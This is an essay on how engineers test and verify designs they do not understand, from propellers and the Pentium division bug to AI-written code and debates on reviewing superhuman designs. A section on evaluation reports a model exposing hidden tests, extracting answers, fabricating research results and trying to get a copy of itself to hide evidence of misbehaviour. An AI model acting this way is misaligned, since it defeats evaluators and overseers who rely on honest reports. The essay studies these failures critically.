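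Four-kilometre arms are too large to build just to test an explanation, but the amplification in the supernova design depends on a 17-metre cavity with 10-gram mirrors, which physicists could build on its own. They could then hold the mirrors still and see whether the amplification disappears.

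## What can tests and proofs establish about a design nobody understands?

Nobody has yet explained most of the gravitational-wave detectors in Krenn's collection. An engineer who wanted to build one anyway would have to rely on measurements and calculations of what it does. Aeroplane designers were in much the same position with propellers a century ago.

### Choosing propellers without a theory

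Between 1916 and 1926, William Durand and Everett Lesley tested 125 propellers in a small wind tunnel at Stanford University. They designed the propellers in families that differed in blade twist and other features of shape, and varied the air speed and rotation speed (Painter, 2023, *The Durand-Lesley Propeller Collection*). Aircraft engineers used the resulting catalogue for many years to match propellers to engines and airframes.

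Walter Vincenti, a Stanford engineer who wrote about the history of his field, presented these tests as an example of *parameter variation*, in which engineers systematically change the features of a device and measure the effect. According to Wikiwand's summary of his book *What Engineers Know and How They Know It*, engineers used the method when they lacked the scientific theory they needed. Durand and Lesley (1925) likewise wrote that no generally accepted theory was comprehensive enough to supply the corrections they needed.

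They still relied on some theory, because a test on a small model is useful only if engineers know how the result carries over to a full-size propeller. Propellers of the same shape should be about equally efficient if they have the same *advance ratio*,

J = V/(nD)

where V is the speed of the air, n the number of turns per second and D the diameter. For example, a 0.9-metre model turning 25 times a second in a wind of 20 metres per second has a ratio of 0.89. A 2.7-metre propeller turning equally fast on an aeroplane flying at 60 metres per second has the same ratio. However, its tips move at about 212 metres per second, against 71 for the model, and air behaves differently as the tips approach the speed of sound (about 340).

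Engineers therefore had reason to check the models against real flights. *Comparison of Tests on Air Propellers in Flight* (Durand and Lesley, 1926) made this comparison for propellers of similar form. Mixson (1928) reported that five full-size propellers were consistently less efficient in flight than model tests had indicated, probably mainly because their tips moved faster.

*Analysis of W. F. Durand's and E. P. Lesley's propeller tests* went back to the measurements to look for the mechanism, and found a straight-line relation between the speed of the propeller's tips and the speed of the air behind it under flight conditions. Vincenti (2001), in *The Experimental Assessment of Engineering Theory as a Tool for Design*, describes research engineers combining experiment and theory to judge how well a theory will work in design.

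The propeller tests are only a partial precedent for opaque designs. Members of a propeller family differ in a few known ways, so a designer could estimate the performance of an untested propeller from tests of similar ones. Optimized parts often have no similar tested parts to compare with. Perry and colleagues found that small changes in an optimizer's settings can produce radically different cantilevers, so testing one may be little help in predicting how the next will perform.

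### How much a run without failures proves

Suppose a design fails in each trial with an unknown probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is large, a long run without failures would be a remarkable coincidence. To find the largest p that is still plausible, engineers can set the chance of that coincidence at 5 per cent:

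(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05
n ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3
p ≈ 3/n

After n trials without a failure, engineers can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate p is below about 3/n. If 300 brackets in a row survive a test, for example, they can be 95 per cent confident that fewer than about 1 in 100 would fail it. The approximation works when p is small, because ln(1 − p) is then close to −p.

Nothing in this calculation depends on how the bracket works, which makes it attractive for opaque designs. But low failure rates take a very long time to establish. For equipment that runs continuously, hours replace trials:

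| Highest acceptable failure rate | Failure-free hours needed | Time with 1,000 copies running |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 hours | 3,000 | 3 hours |
| 1 in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 12.5 days |
| 1 in 10 million hours | 30 million | 3.4 years |
| 1 in a billion hours | 3 billion | 342 years |

The last row is realistic for systems whose failure could kill people. Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, say that such systems have traditionally had to keep the probability of failure between about 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁹ for missions of 1 to 10 hours. For the strictest case, 10⁻⁹ over 10 hours, they calculated that testing one copy until it failed would take 1.14 million years on average. Waiting for the first failure among 10,000 copies would still take 114 years, and they note that such systems usually cost too much to test more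 than ten copies.

Systems that receive inputs infrequently are easier to test. If a system receives one input a day and testers can try ten a second, reaching the same target takes about 1.3 years. But a flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot run them much faster than they arrive in flight.

Even if fixing faults makes a program more reliable at a predictable rate, reaching a strict target can take an impractical amount of testing. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the chance of failure per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to below 0.001 after the sixth. If that trend continued, the program would reach the strictest target after 23 fixes, but finding the 23rd fault alone would take about 340,000 years of testing.

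Another approach is to have separate teams write three versions of the program and use the majority output. If each version fails once in a million runs, independently of the others, two will fail together only about three times in a trillion runs. Butler and Finelli object that nobody can test the assumption of independence at such low rates, and that it proved false at higher ones. In an experiment by John Knight and Nancy Leveson, 27 versions of one program processed a million inputs, and versions failed together far more often than independence would predict. Three designs optimized against the same simulator would be no safer than one, because all three could exploit the same error in it.

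Littlewood, in *The Problems of Assessing Software Reliability*, agrees that the levels of reliability people can justify scientifically are "relatively modest". A reviewer who understands a flight control program can't show that its chance of failure is as low as one in a billion either, so this limit is not an argument for reviewing designs by understanding them. Butler and Finelli conclude that at the one-in-a-billion level, people have to choose between methods by extrapolation or reasoning, without experiments to show which is better.

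### Conditions that the trials left out

The 3/n rule also assumes that the design will face the same mix of conditions in use as it did in the trials. Testing a bracket under a static load for a thousand hours, for example, gives no bound on how often it will fail when an engine shakes it.

Engineers who know how a part fails can predict how long it will last under conditions they haven't tested. For example, if a bracket's fatigue life falls with the fifth power of the stress, doubling the stress shortens its life by a factor of 2⁵ = 32, so one hour of testing at double stress counts as 32 hours of normal use. This calculation is valid only if the same kind of crack causes the failure at both stresses. If doubling the load makes a thin strut buckle, the test doesn't measure fatigue life.

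Without such knowledge, an hour of testing is evidence about only one hour of operation in the tested conditions. Thompson and Layzell's partial explanation of the tone detector was useful in a similar way, because they learned more from it about the circuit's long-term behaviour than they could have from a short test.

### Proving that no input makes two circuits differ

A digital circuit has an exact correct output for each input, so engineers can sometimes prove that it always produces the right one. A 64-bit adder has 2¹²⁸ possible input pairs, or about 3.4 × 10³⁸, which is far too many to test. An *equivalence checker* instead searches for a proof that covers all of them at once.

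The checker connects the new circuit and a trusted one to the same inputs. It compares each pair of matching outputs with an XOR gate, which gives 1 when the two differ, and feeds the results into an OR gate. The whole circuit, called a *miter*, outputs 1 whenever any pair differs. The two circuits are equivalent if no input makes the miter output 1.

*Datapath Combinational Equivalence Checking With Hybrid Sweeping Engines and Parallelization* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes how a checker then translates the miter into a logical formula and gives it to a *SAT solver*, a program that either finds values that make the formula true or proves that there are none. Any values it finds give an input for which the circuits produce different outputs, which shows engineers where to start looking for the mistake.

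The carry out of one position in an adder gives a small example. Let a and b be the two bits and c the carry coming in. One circuit computes

(a AND b) OR ((a XOR b) AND c)

and another computes

(a AND b) OR ((a OR b) AND c)

The circuits' outputs can differ only when a XOR b differs from a OR b, which happens only when a and b are both 1. But then a AND b is 1, so both circuits output 1 whatever c is. This proves that the circuits always give the same output, without checking all eight input combinations.

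Checkers extend such arguments to large circuits by *sweeping*. They run random inputs through both circuits to find pairs of internal points whose values always seem to match, then try to prove that each pair matches for every input, working from the inputs towards the outputs. They merge each proven pair into one signal, which makes the next proof easier. For two adders that pass the carry along from position to position, 64 short arguments like the one above can cover all 2¹²⁸ input pairs.

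Multipliers are much harder to check. Chen and colleagues report that modern SAT solvers could not prove in 12 hours that two 16-bit multipliers always produce the same middle output bit. A different technique, which in effect calculates the results for all inputs in bulk, took four minutes, but its memory use doubles with each added input bit. Their tool chooses between the two techniques for each pair of points it compares. On 50 industrial circuits, it proved 23 more cases than a leading checker.

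A checker that runs out of time gives no result, so engineers may have to discard a correct circuit or fall back on tests. Sweeping also depends on finding internal points where the two circuits agree, so a rewritten circuit that has little in common with the original is likely to be harder to check. An optimizer with more freedom may therefore produce more circuits that nobody can understand or prove correct.

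### What the proof leaves out

An equivalence proof applies to a model that treats every signal as 0 or 1 and leaves out temperature and voltage. *Intel's $475 million error* (2024), a study of faults in Intel's processors, describes early 386 chips that sometimes multiplied 32-bit numbers wrongly at particular combinations of temperature, voltage and clock frequency. The layout had too little electrical margin for the worst case. A proof about the logic could not have found this fault, which is one reason that sign-off includes other checks.

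People also have to decide what to prove. An equivalence checker needs a trusted circuit to compare the design against, and other kinds of formal verification need a written statement of what the circuit should do. Either one can be wrong, and the Pentium shows how easily experts can miss the mistake.

### The Pentium's missing table entries

Intel released the Pentium in 1993 with a faster method of division. At each step the chip looked up the next digit of the answer, from −2 to 2, in a table with 2,048 entries. Negative digits let the chip correct an earlier digit that was slightly too high. In decimal, a chip that picks 3 as the first digit of 29 can correct it with a second digit of −1, since 30 − 1 = 29.

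Five entries in the chip's division table contained 0 instead of 2, an error too large for later digits to correct. Pratt (1995), in *Anatomy of the Pentium Bug*, works through a borderline case where the remainder is 3 and the divisor is 1.125. The chip should subtract 2 × 1.125 = 2.25, which leaves 0.75, and multiply by 4 to get 3 for the next step. Because the table gives 0, the chip subtracts nothing, and 3 × 4 = 12 is too large for the register, so it is stored as −4.

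Only about one in 9 billion random divisions on Intel's Pentium chip used a bad entry in the chip's lookup table. Intel's own tests found the fault in May 1994. That October, Thomas Nicely, a mathematics professor, noticed wrong results in his calculations with prime numbers. Intel eventually offered every customer a replacement, at a cost of $475 million.

Pratt argues that the usual approach to testing, which tries to exercise every part of a design, can miss errors like this. If the designers wrongly believe that no division can reach certain table entries, nobody writes a test for those entries. Random testing does not depend on what the designers believe. By the 3/n rule, ruling out a failure rate of one in 9 billion takes about 27 billion random divisions. Pratt estimates that 9 billion divisions take 75 minutes, so a finished chip could have run all 27 billion in under four hours,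 provided that testers had a reliable way to check the answers.

Random numbers are also a poor guide to the data users work with. When Pratt subtracted a millionth from whole numbers below 100 and divided the results, about one in 400 divisions had a relative error of at least one in a million. Intel estimated that a typical user would meet the fault once in 27,000 years, while IBM, which sold computers containing the chip but also had a competing processor, thought it could affect customers every few days. The estimates differed because they assumed different data, and neither showed how often a particular customer's program would fail.

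A proof could have found the Pentium division error, but only a proof of the right statement. Intel blamed a script that left out entries when it loaded the chip's lookup table. *Intel's $475 million error* reconstructs the table from the transistors of a faulty chip and identifies 16 missing entries, 11 of them harmless. The pattern matches a mathematical mistake in the boundary of the region that should contain 2. If that account is right, the designers could have proved that the table respected their boundary, since the boundary was wrong, but they would have failed to prove that the chip divides correctly.

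Pratt also warns that proofs checked only by hand can do harm, because designers reassured by one may see little point in having a computer check it. He does not show that this happened at Intel. Robert Colwell, who designed a later Intel processor, wrote that the engineers had relied on a faulty proof, but *Intel's $475 million error* rejects his story because Colwell assumes that the previous processor had a similar table, which it did not.

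People then had to understand the divider to deal with the fault. Tim Coe, an engineer who had designed similar hardware, recognized traces of a particular algorithm in the numbers that divided wrongly. He built a model that reproduced most of the errors and used it to find much larger ones. *The Mathematics of the Pentium Division Bug* (Edelman, 1997) proves that every divisor at risk has six 1s in a row at particular positions. Terje Mathisen and Cleve Moler worked out a software fix that detects such divisors and multiplies both the dividend and divisor by a constant before dividing. This moves them away from the bad entries without changing the answer.

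If an optimizer had produced a division circuit that nobody understood, engineers would have had a list of wrong answers but no way to tell which other divisions would fail. They could still have replaced it with a circuit they had proved correct, but only in new chips.

### Tests that the optimizer can see

Search creates a further problem for tests, even if the optimizer knows nothing about them except the score. Suppose every candidate design fails 1 per cent of the time, and the evaluator accepts any candidate that passes 300 trials. One candidate has a chance of 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5 per cent, of passing by luck. Among 100 such candidates, the chance that at least one passes is

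1 − (1 − 0.049)¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99.3 per cent

The search will almost certainly find a design with a perfect record, although none of the candidates is better than the others. The 3/n rule does not apply to these 300 trials, because the search selected the design for passing them. It does apply to new trials of the finished design, where the design would again have only a 5 per cent chance of passing by luck. Reviewers therefore need trials that the search did not use.

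A language model that writes and runs code can pass a test by luck, but it can also find hidden information about the test. In June, METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, published its tests of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on software tasks. The tests were meant to estimate the model's *time horizon*, which is how long a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. On some tasks the model put code in its intermediate submissions that exposed the hidden tests. On another it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR counts such behaviour as cheating, and detected it more often in GPT-5.6 Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same setup.

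| Treatment of the cheating attempts | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR doesn't consider any of these figures a robust measurement, and says that prompts and the wording of tasks can affect how often a model cheats. OpenAI had to approve the text before publication, though METR says this did not change its conclusions. In documentation quoted by R&D World, OpenAI also acknowledges "instances of the model cheating on tasks and fabricating research results".

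A model that designs circuits or brackets could exploit its evaluator in the same way. If it can read the test programs, it can produce a processor that does well on those programs and badly on others, which is why OpenAI scored its processor designs on programs that the models had not seen. An equivalence proof is harder to exploit because it covers every input, but the model could still exploit a gap in the specification or an error in the checker. Reviewers can reduce the risk from checker errors by keeping the checker out of the model's reach, but someone has to read the specification to find gaps in it.

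### What margins, monitoring and staged release can replace

Reviewers who don't understand a design are less likely to notice that a requirement is missing. Tests rarely help, because people write them from the same list of requirements. One evolved lens met every formal requirement but was more than 20 metres thick, and anyone who worked with lenses would have rejected it. Lack of understanding also makes it harder to diagnose a failure and to change the design without breaking something else. Engineers can make up for some of this by adding margins, watching the design in use and releasing it in stages.

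A *margin* is strength, time or voltage beyond a design's calculated needs. McClelland's brackets generally broke only at loads far above the prediction, so a moderate error in the expected load would have done no harm. But extra strength against a listed load may not help against a load applied elsewhere, as with Yang and Wang's cantilevers. An optimizer that minimizes weight will also remove any margin that the constraints don't require.

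Intel used a kind of margin when it corrected the Pentium. It put a 2 in the five missing entries of the table and in every unused entry as well. The chip would then divide correctly even if a division reached an entry that the designers had thought unreachable. The simpler pattern also took about a third less circuitry.

Monitoring works only if someone can see the failure. The Pentium's errors were usually in the ninth or tenth decimal digit, and apparently only Nicely noticed them in actual use. He could confirm the fault because his older computers gave the right answer. A crack in a bracket is easier to see, but an inspector who doesn't know where the part carries its load may look in the wrong place.

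Monitoring is harder still when the system can change its behaviour in response. METR was somewhat reassured that OpenAI's monitoring had caught incidents inside the company, including attempts by the model to get another copy of itself to hide evidence of misbehaviour. But METR says it might become more worried if later models showed far fewer such incidents, because the models could have learned to avoid detection.

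In a staged release, a few people use the design first, and more follow if nothing goes wrong, as in drug trials. Suppose 100 devices run for 1,000 hours each without a failure. The 3/n rule puts the failure rate below about 3 in 100,000 hours. If the next stage has 1,000 devices running for 1,000 hours each, up to about 30 of them could fail. Each tenfold increase could lead to about 30 failures even if the previous stage had none. That many failures may be acceptable for a household appliance, but not for an aircraft.

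Staged release also requires some way to stop or repair the devices already in use. Intel could not correct the division fault in chips it had sold, because their internal instructions were permanently fixed. Starting with the Pentium Pro in 1995, its processors could load small corrections when the computer starts, a feature Intel had originally added for testing. Someone still has to find out what is wrong before a fault can be corrected this way.

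## How well do human reviewers catch faults in machine-made designs?

Margins, monitoring and staged release limit the harm from faults that reviewers miss, but few researchers have measured how often reviewers miss them. Researchers could measure this directly for physical designs with a simple experiment. They would plant known faults in some of a set of optimized brackets, give engineers the whole set and count the faults they found. They would also need to count the sound brackets that the engineers rejected, because a reviewer who rejected every unfamiliar design would miss no faults.

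There is little evidence on how well human reviewers catch faults in machine-made designs. Most published experiments on engineering design have asked people to choose between designs or to work with an AI's suggestions, and the most detailed figures on reviewers at work come from a software company.

### Choosing between drones

Xu, Martelaro and McComb (2025), in *Ceci N'est Pas un Drone*, asked 156 students at an American university to choose between drones that an AI system had designed. Of the students, 29 were drone pilots or hobbyists and 127 were taking a second-year engineering design course. They chose drones for three tasks, such as carrying monitoring equipment over wildfires, from sets of 2, 8 and 16. They made each choice with only a 3D picture of each drone, with only its performance figures, and with both.

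Xu and colleagues simulated all the drones and ranked them by hover time, cost and two measures of lift, weighted equally. The students picked the top-ranked drone most often when they saw only the numbers. In the two-drone task, the better drone looked odd. Of the 155 people who chose it from the numbers alone, 55 switched to the conventional one when they could also see the drones. In the 16-drone task, 14 of the 66 people who had picked the best drone from the numbers switched to one particular drone that looked more conventional. Students also picked the best drone less often when choosing from 8 or 16 drones than from 2.

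One student wrote of the drone with the best figures, "I don't think it would actually work in real life". The student may have been prejudiced against an odd shape, or may have judged the drone soundly. The wildfire task required a drone that flew steadily in a cross-wind, but neither the figures nor the ranking included steadiness. A student who chose a symmetrical drone for its steadiness would have counted as wrong. Xu and colleagues accept that the pictures may contain information that their simulator left out, so the study can't show which explanation is right.

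They recommend that design tools let people work with the numbers first and then see the pictures. This could stop reviewers from dismissing a good design at first sight, but reviewers would still need the picture to catch a fault like that of the 20-metre lens.

The participants were all students, and they were trying to pick the best drone rather than find a fault. The study is therefore better evidence that appearance influences engineers' choices than of how many bad designs they would approve.

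### Working with an AI's suggestions

In *A cautionary tale about the impact of AI on human design teams*, Zhang, Raina and colleagues (2021) gave a deep-learning AI to design teams whose members worked apart from one another, and abruptly changed the problem partway through. The AI improved weak teams' performance before the change but hurt strong teams throughout. This could happen if its suggestions were mediocre, improving on weak teams' ideas but replacing better ones in strong teams. Strong teams could also have lost time considering suggestions they then rejected.

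*Decoding the agility of artificial intelligence-assisted human design teams* (2022) reports a more favourable result, with AI-assisted teams performing better, coping better with disruptions and exploring a wider range of solutions. The effect of an AI assistant evidently depends on the assistant, the task and the team. Both studies measured how well teams designed, which is only indirect evidence of how well they would check somebody else's design.

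Evidence that engineers rely too much on AI is mostly anecdotal. In *To Use or to Refuse?* (2025), a study of engineering design students, one team bought everything an AI had suggested, reported "significant mistakes" as a result, and became more cautious. In *Surrendering and Reclaiming Judgment* (2026), a software engineering student in a focus group said that when the AI does the work, "you don't actually see the issues with that design". A reviewer who receives a finished design has to look for problems that they would have run into while working it out themselves.

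*Artificial Intelligence in Mechanical Engineering* (2026) warns that engineers may rely too much on AI when they are short of time or money, but it does not measure how often this happens.

### Reviewing code written by AI

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software firm whose chief technology officer asked its engineers in June 2025 to use AI to double their output within a year. The firm measured output in *pull requests*, which are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before anyone merges them into the main version. The data cover 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026. By the end of that period, AI was writing about 90 per cent of pull requests, according to the company's own labels.

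| Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Share merged | 91% | 85% |
| Share that at least one person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share on which a human reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Share that an AI tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, so for every 100 in early 2025 there were about 310 in April 2026. If the percentages in the table apply to the same months, the number that no person reviewed rose from 11 to about 99, and the number without a written comment from a human reviewer rose from 61 to about 245.

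The number of reviewers grew only 1.5 times, so each handled about twice as many pull requests. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month but approved about twice as many as before without comment. Some of these approvals may have followed a careful reading, but the records don't show which.

Human reviewers scrutinized the AI's code. Pull requests written by AI received about 9 per cent more human comments than others of similar size by the same author in the same month, and took about 20 per cent longer to go from the first human review to merging. He and colleagues conclude that the company kept up by letting work bypass its human reviewers, since the reviewers had not become faster.

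### What a flat revert rate can hide

The share of pull requests that were reverts fell slightly. A revert undoes an earlier pull request, usually because the earlier one caused trouble, so one might expect that share to rise if reviewers were letting many more faults through.

A fault leads to a revert only if someone notices it, traces it to a particular change and decides to undo that change instead of writing a fix. The share of changes that people revert is therefore roughly

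reverted share = f × d × u

where f is the share of changes with a fault, d is the chance that someone notices the fault and finds its source, and u is the chance that they then undo the change. If 4 per cent of changes are faulty, people trace half of the faults and undo half of those changes, the reverted share is 1 per cent. If 8 per cent are faulty and people trace only a quarter of the faults, the share is still 1 per cent, although three times as many faults remain in the code. People who read less of the code may well trace fewer faults.

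He and colleagues also checked whether developers fixed faulty changes instead of reverting them. In the 7 or 14 days after a developer's AI-written change was merged, that developer was no more likely to open a bug fix in the same part of the code than to open a new feature. But this check misses fixes by other people and faults that surface later. Over the whole study, bug fixes per developer grew 2.6 times and new features 2.1 times, and the records don't show whether the extra fixes were for old faults or new ones.

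The flat revert rate is still useful evidence, because reverts should have become more common if the AI's code had often visibly broken things within a few days. But He et al. rule out only a sudden drop in quality, and they note that their measures miss undetected defects, serious incidents and code that becomes harder to maintain. The rate could also have stayed flat because the AI reviewers caught as many faults as the people they replaced, or because the earlier human reviews caught few of the faults that lead to reverts.

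The company had unlimited budgets for AI tools and many new projects, so results may differ at other firms. The check also covered only two weeks, and hardware faults can take much longer to appear. A fatigue crack in a bracket might take years to grow, so a similar two-week study would miss it.

### Two programs, the same failures

Replacing human reviewers with AI is safer if the AI reviewers don't miss the same faults as the AI that wrote the code. Likewise, adding a second AI reviewer helps more if it doesn't miss the same faults as the first. Suppose each reviewer misses 20 of every 100 faults. If their misses are unrelated, the second misses 20 per cent of the 20 faults the first missed, so 4 get past both. If the second misses 90 per cent of those 20, 18 get past both, and the second review catches only 2 more faults.

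*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) describes the experiment that Butler and Finelli cited against assuming that failures are independent. Twenty-seven students, 9 at the University of Virginia and 18 at the University of California, Irvine, each wrote a version of the same program without discussing it with one another. The program used radar data to determine whether to launch a missile interceptor. Each version had to pass 200 tests before it was run on a million random inputs, and 23 of the 27 gave correct results on more than 99.9 per cent of those inputs.

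If two programs fail independently, the expected number of inputs on which both fail is

(failures of the first × failures of the second) / 1,000,000

One of the Virginia programs failed 323 times and one of the California programs failed 936 times. If their failures had been independent, they would have failed together about 0.3 times on average, but the California program failed on all 323 inputs where the Virginia program failed. Anyone using it to check the Virginia program would therefore have had a faulty checker every time that program failed.

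Two or more of the 27 programs failed on the same input 1,255 times. Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026) calculates that independent failures would have produced about 127 such cases. The shared mistakes were often subtle. For example, three points lie on a straight line if the angle at one of them is 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student forgot the 180-degree case. Knight and Leveson did not think the specification caused these mistakes, since they had already corrected it after an earlier experiment. They suggest that some parts of a problem may be harder than others, so different people get them wrong in the same way. They also caution that their result is for one small program and does not mean that using several versions never helps.

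### Language models that share mistakes

*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) repeated the experiment with AI systems as the programmers. The study combined five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, 48 of which passed the initial tests. In 429 cases, two or more of these programs failed on the same input, compared with about 115 expected if they had failed independently. Programs written in different languages and by different companies' models often failed on exactly the same inputs.

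The most common mistake was in geometry. The programs had to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size, and many of them calculated the circle that passes through all three points. For the points (0, 0), (10, 0) and (5, 1), that circle has a radius of 13, but a circle of radius 5 centred on (5, 0) contains all three. Programs with this mistake would wrongly report that the points do not fit inside a circle of radius 6.

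Using several programs still helped. When Ron and colleagues took the majority answer of every group of three, the average number of failures fell from 387 to 131. The worst single program failed 10,469 times and the worst group 419 times. A vote removes a mistake that only one program makes, but not one that two share. None of the accepted programs written with OpenAI's Codex failed, so one of them could have exposed the circle mistake in the others. However, an engineer choosing a checker before the tests would not have known which tool to pick.

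*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 models on 224 programming problems. A vote among five programs raised average reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44 per cent of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs in a vote came from the same model, this share was below 30 per cent. Different models therefore check one another better than copies of the same model do, but they still share many mistakes.

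Researchers have found similar overlaps outside programming. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models that answered a test question wrongly chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time. A vote among 15 models answered 84.3 per cent of the questions correctly, compared with 90.5 per cent for the best single model. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of three companies' models on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation was 0.77, where 0 means the errors are unrelated and 1 means they rise and fall exactly together. The correlation for human forecasters is usually 0.1 to 0.3.

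Better models may not solve the problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models tended to have more strongly correlated errors, so a second model is less likely to catch the mistakes they still make.

The most direct comparison of human and AI reviewers comes from scientific peer review. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) had 45 scientists assess reviews of papers from the *Nature* family of journals. Two AI reviewers made the same criticism of the same part of a paper 20.9 per cent of the time, two human reviewers 3.4 per cent, and one of each 5.1 per cent, so a mixed pair raises a wider range of criticisms than two AI reviewers. Of the points that only AI reviewers raised, 81.8 per cent were correct. The study recommends adding AI reviewers to a panel of human reviewers instead of replacing the panel.

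### A design system that checks itself

Cognichip sells an AI system that writes a chip's logic and then verifies it. In Tom's Hardware's *Cognichip reveals how its new AI-assisted program can slash chip design times*, chief product officer Stelios Diamantidis says that "our system is self-verified" and that the company wants designers to design while the system does the checking. In Cognichip's main example, the system worked from a customer's 55-page specification of the chip's internal organization. It wrote the logic and the tests, ran simulations and corrected the errors it found. Cognichip says this took one engineer 10 days, compared with about 20 weeks for a full team using conventional methods. The company has not disclosed how complex the design was.

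The company also reports that the tests achieved over 90 per cent *coverage*, meaning that they exercised over 90 per cent of the situations on a list. Coverage does not measure whether the tests' expected answers were right.

Suppose a specification requires a buffer to refuse new data "at 16 items". The customer means that it should hold 16 and refuse the 17th, but the system writes logic that refuses the 16th and a test that expects this. The test passes, and the coverage figure counts the full buffer as tested. Self-verification can't catch a misreading that went into both the logic and the test, though it can catch a slip in the logic that conflicts with the test.

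Cognichip's customers still use conventional tools for sign-off, as OpenAI's engineers did for Jalapeño, but those tools would not catch the misreading either, because they work on the assumption that the logic is correct. Cognichip's estimates of speed and power get a more independent check, because other companies' tools do the physical design and will show whether the estimates were right.

Asking another model to write the tests would help less than it might seem. One student in the focus groups checked an AI's answer with a different model, and the models "kept giving similar answers". An engineer could provide a stronger check by writing some of the tests from the specification before looking at the logic or the system's own tests. The engineer could still make the same mistake as the system, since Knight and Leveson's students at two universities made the same mistakes without talking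 to each other, but the engineer could ask the customer what "at 16 items" means.

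## Does human review still work for designs beyond what any human could devise?

Reviewers can raise useful questions because they know the field. An engineer has to notice that "at 16 items" is ambiguous before asking a customer what it means. Even the engineers who couldn't explain the bends in an evolved antenna understood radio waves and knew what an antenna has to do. AI researchers have argued for years about what would happen to review if the designer knew far more than any reviewer. Most of them have in mind *artificial general intelligence* (AGI), an AI that matches people at every intellectual task, or something more capable, but the argument also applies to a program that surpasses people only at design.

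### Yudkowsky's argument

In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, argues that people cannot check a plan or invention big enough to change the world's situation if it comes from an AI much more capable than themselves. Such an AI considers options that people don't, so they can't consider every possibility or foresee all the consequences of its output. The output also takes effect through the real world, which people only partly understand. And a plan that people couldn't have made themselves relies on something they don't know, so their own knowledge isn't enough to work out the results.

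Human review can still work even though people can't follow every option the AI considers, because reviewers only have to judge the finished design. How much the real world complicates that judgment depends on the design. A proof can show that an adder's logic gives the right sum for every pair of numbers, whereas a drug acts on a body that nobody fully understands. Yudkowsky accepts a version of this when he says that a superintelligence might not be able to beat a person at something as simple as noughts and crosses. But he also says that if people can fully understand the effects of an AI's actions in advance, the AI must be much weaker than humans in that domain. Nvidia's adders are a counterexample, at least in their logic, because engineers knew in advance that whatever the program found would add correctly.

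Yudkowsky illustrates the problem of missing knowledge with an air conditioner. Someone in the thirteenth century could study a complete and accurate design and still not see why the air comes out cold, because the machine relies on physical laws that nobody knew at the time. They could switch it on and feel the cold air, but they would find it much harder to think of its side effects. Chemists introduced chlorofluorocarbons as refrigerants around 1930, partly because these gases don't burn and are barely poisonous. It was not until 1974 that Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that the gases could destroy ozone high in the atmosphere. The refrigerators had worked as intended, and nobody had thought to test them for this effect.

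People can often test whether a design works without understanding it, but the tests miss side effects that nobody suspects. Yudkowsky would add that some actions can't be tested at all, because a serious enough mistake leaves no one to learn from it. He says people could solve the problem given a century and unlimited attempts. His argument is therefore strongest for large, irreversible actions and much weaker for a bracket, since engineers can break a few copies before one flies.

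### Is checking easier than inventing?

Paul Christiano, a researcher in AI alignment (making AI systems do what people intend), replies that checking is much easier than inventing in almost every field. For example, a mediocre computer scientist can recognize an important new idea that they would never have had, and testing whether a quantum computer works is far easier than building one. He bases this on experience in research and development, where people routinely rely on work they couldn't have done.

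An answer can be much easier to check than to find. To find the two prime factors of 8,633 by trial, a person might divide it by 23 primes before reaching 89. Someone given the factors 89 and 97 needs only one multiplication to check them. Cook (2024), in *Asymmetric generation / verification costs*, describes the same problem with two primes of 1,000 digits each. A computer can check the answer in a split second, but finding it is practically impossible. The factors are a *certificate*, a piece of evidence that lets someone confirm a claim quickly.

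John Wentworth, another alignment researcher, objects that examples like this come from problems people selected because the answers are easy to check. His own example is that anyone can write a computer program that eventually stops, but Alan Turing proved that no procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will stop. Christiano answers that a reviewer doesn't have to deal with every possible program. If it isn't obvious that a program stops, the reviewer can send it back and ask for a clearer one.

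In *Program Analysis is Harder than Verification*, Cousot, Giacobazzi and Ranzato study assertions about programs, such as "this number is never negative". They formalize the common belief that finding true assertions is harder than checking supplied ones. They also prove a version of Rice's theorem, which says roughly that no procedure can decide, for every program, whether it behaves in a given way. So checking an assertion can be easier than finding one and still fail in some cases.

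Sending back a design whose correctness nobody can make clear is a good answer, but the reviewer then gives up every such design that works. Chip engineers already do this when an equivalence checker runs out of time on a correct circuit and they have to use a different circuit. Reviewers would probably give up more working designs if the best ones had less and less in common with anything people already trusted.

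### Not knowing what to look for

Wentworth's main objection is that people often don't know what to check. In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), he predicts that if he researched an ordinary thing in his house in depth, such as his keyboard, water bottle or refrigerator, he would usually find a flaw that he had overlooked but would have paid to avoid. Manufacturers have little reason to fix a flaw that buyers don't notice.

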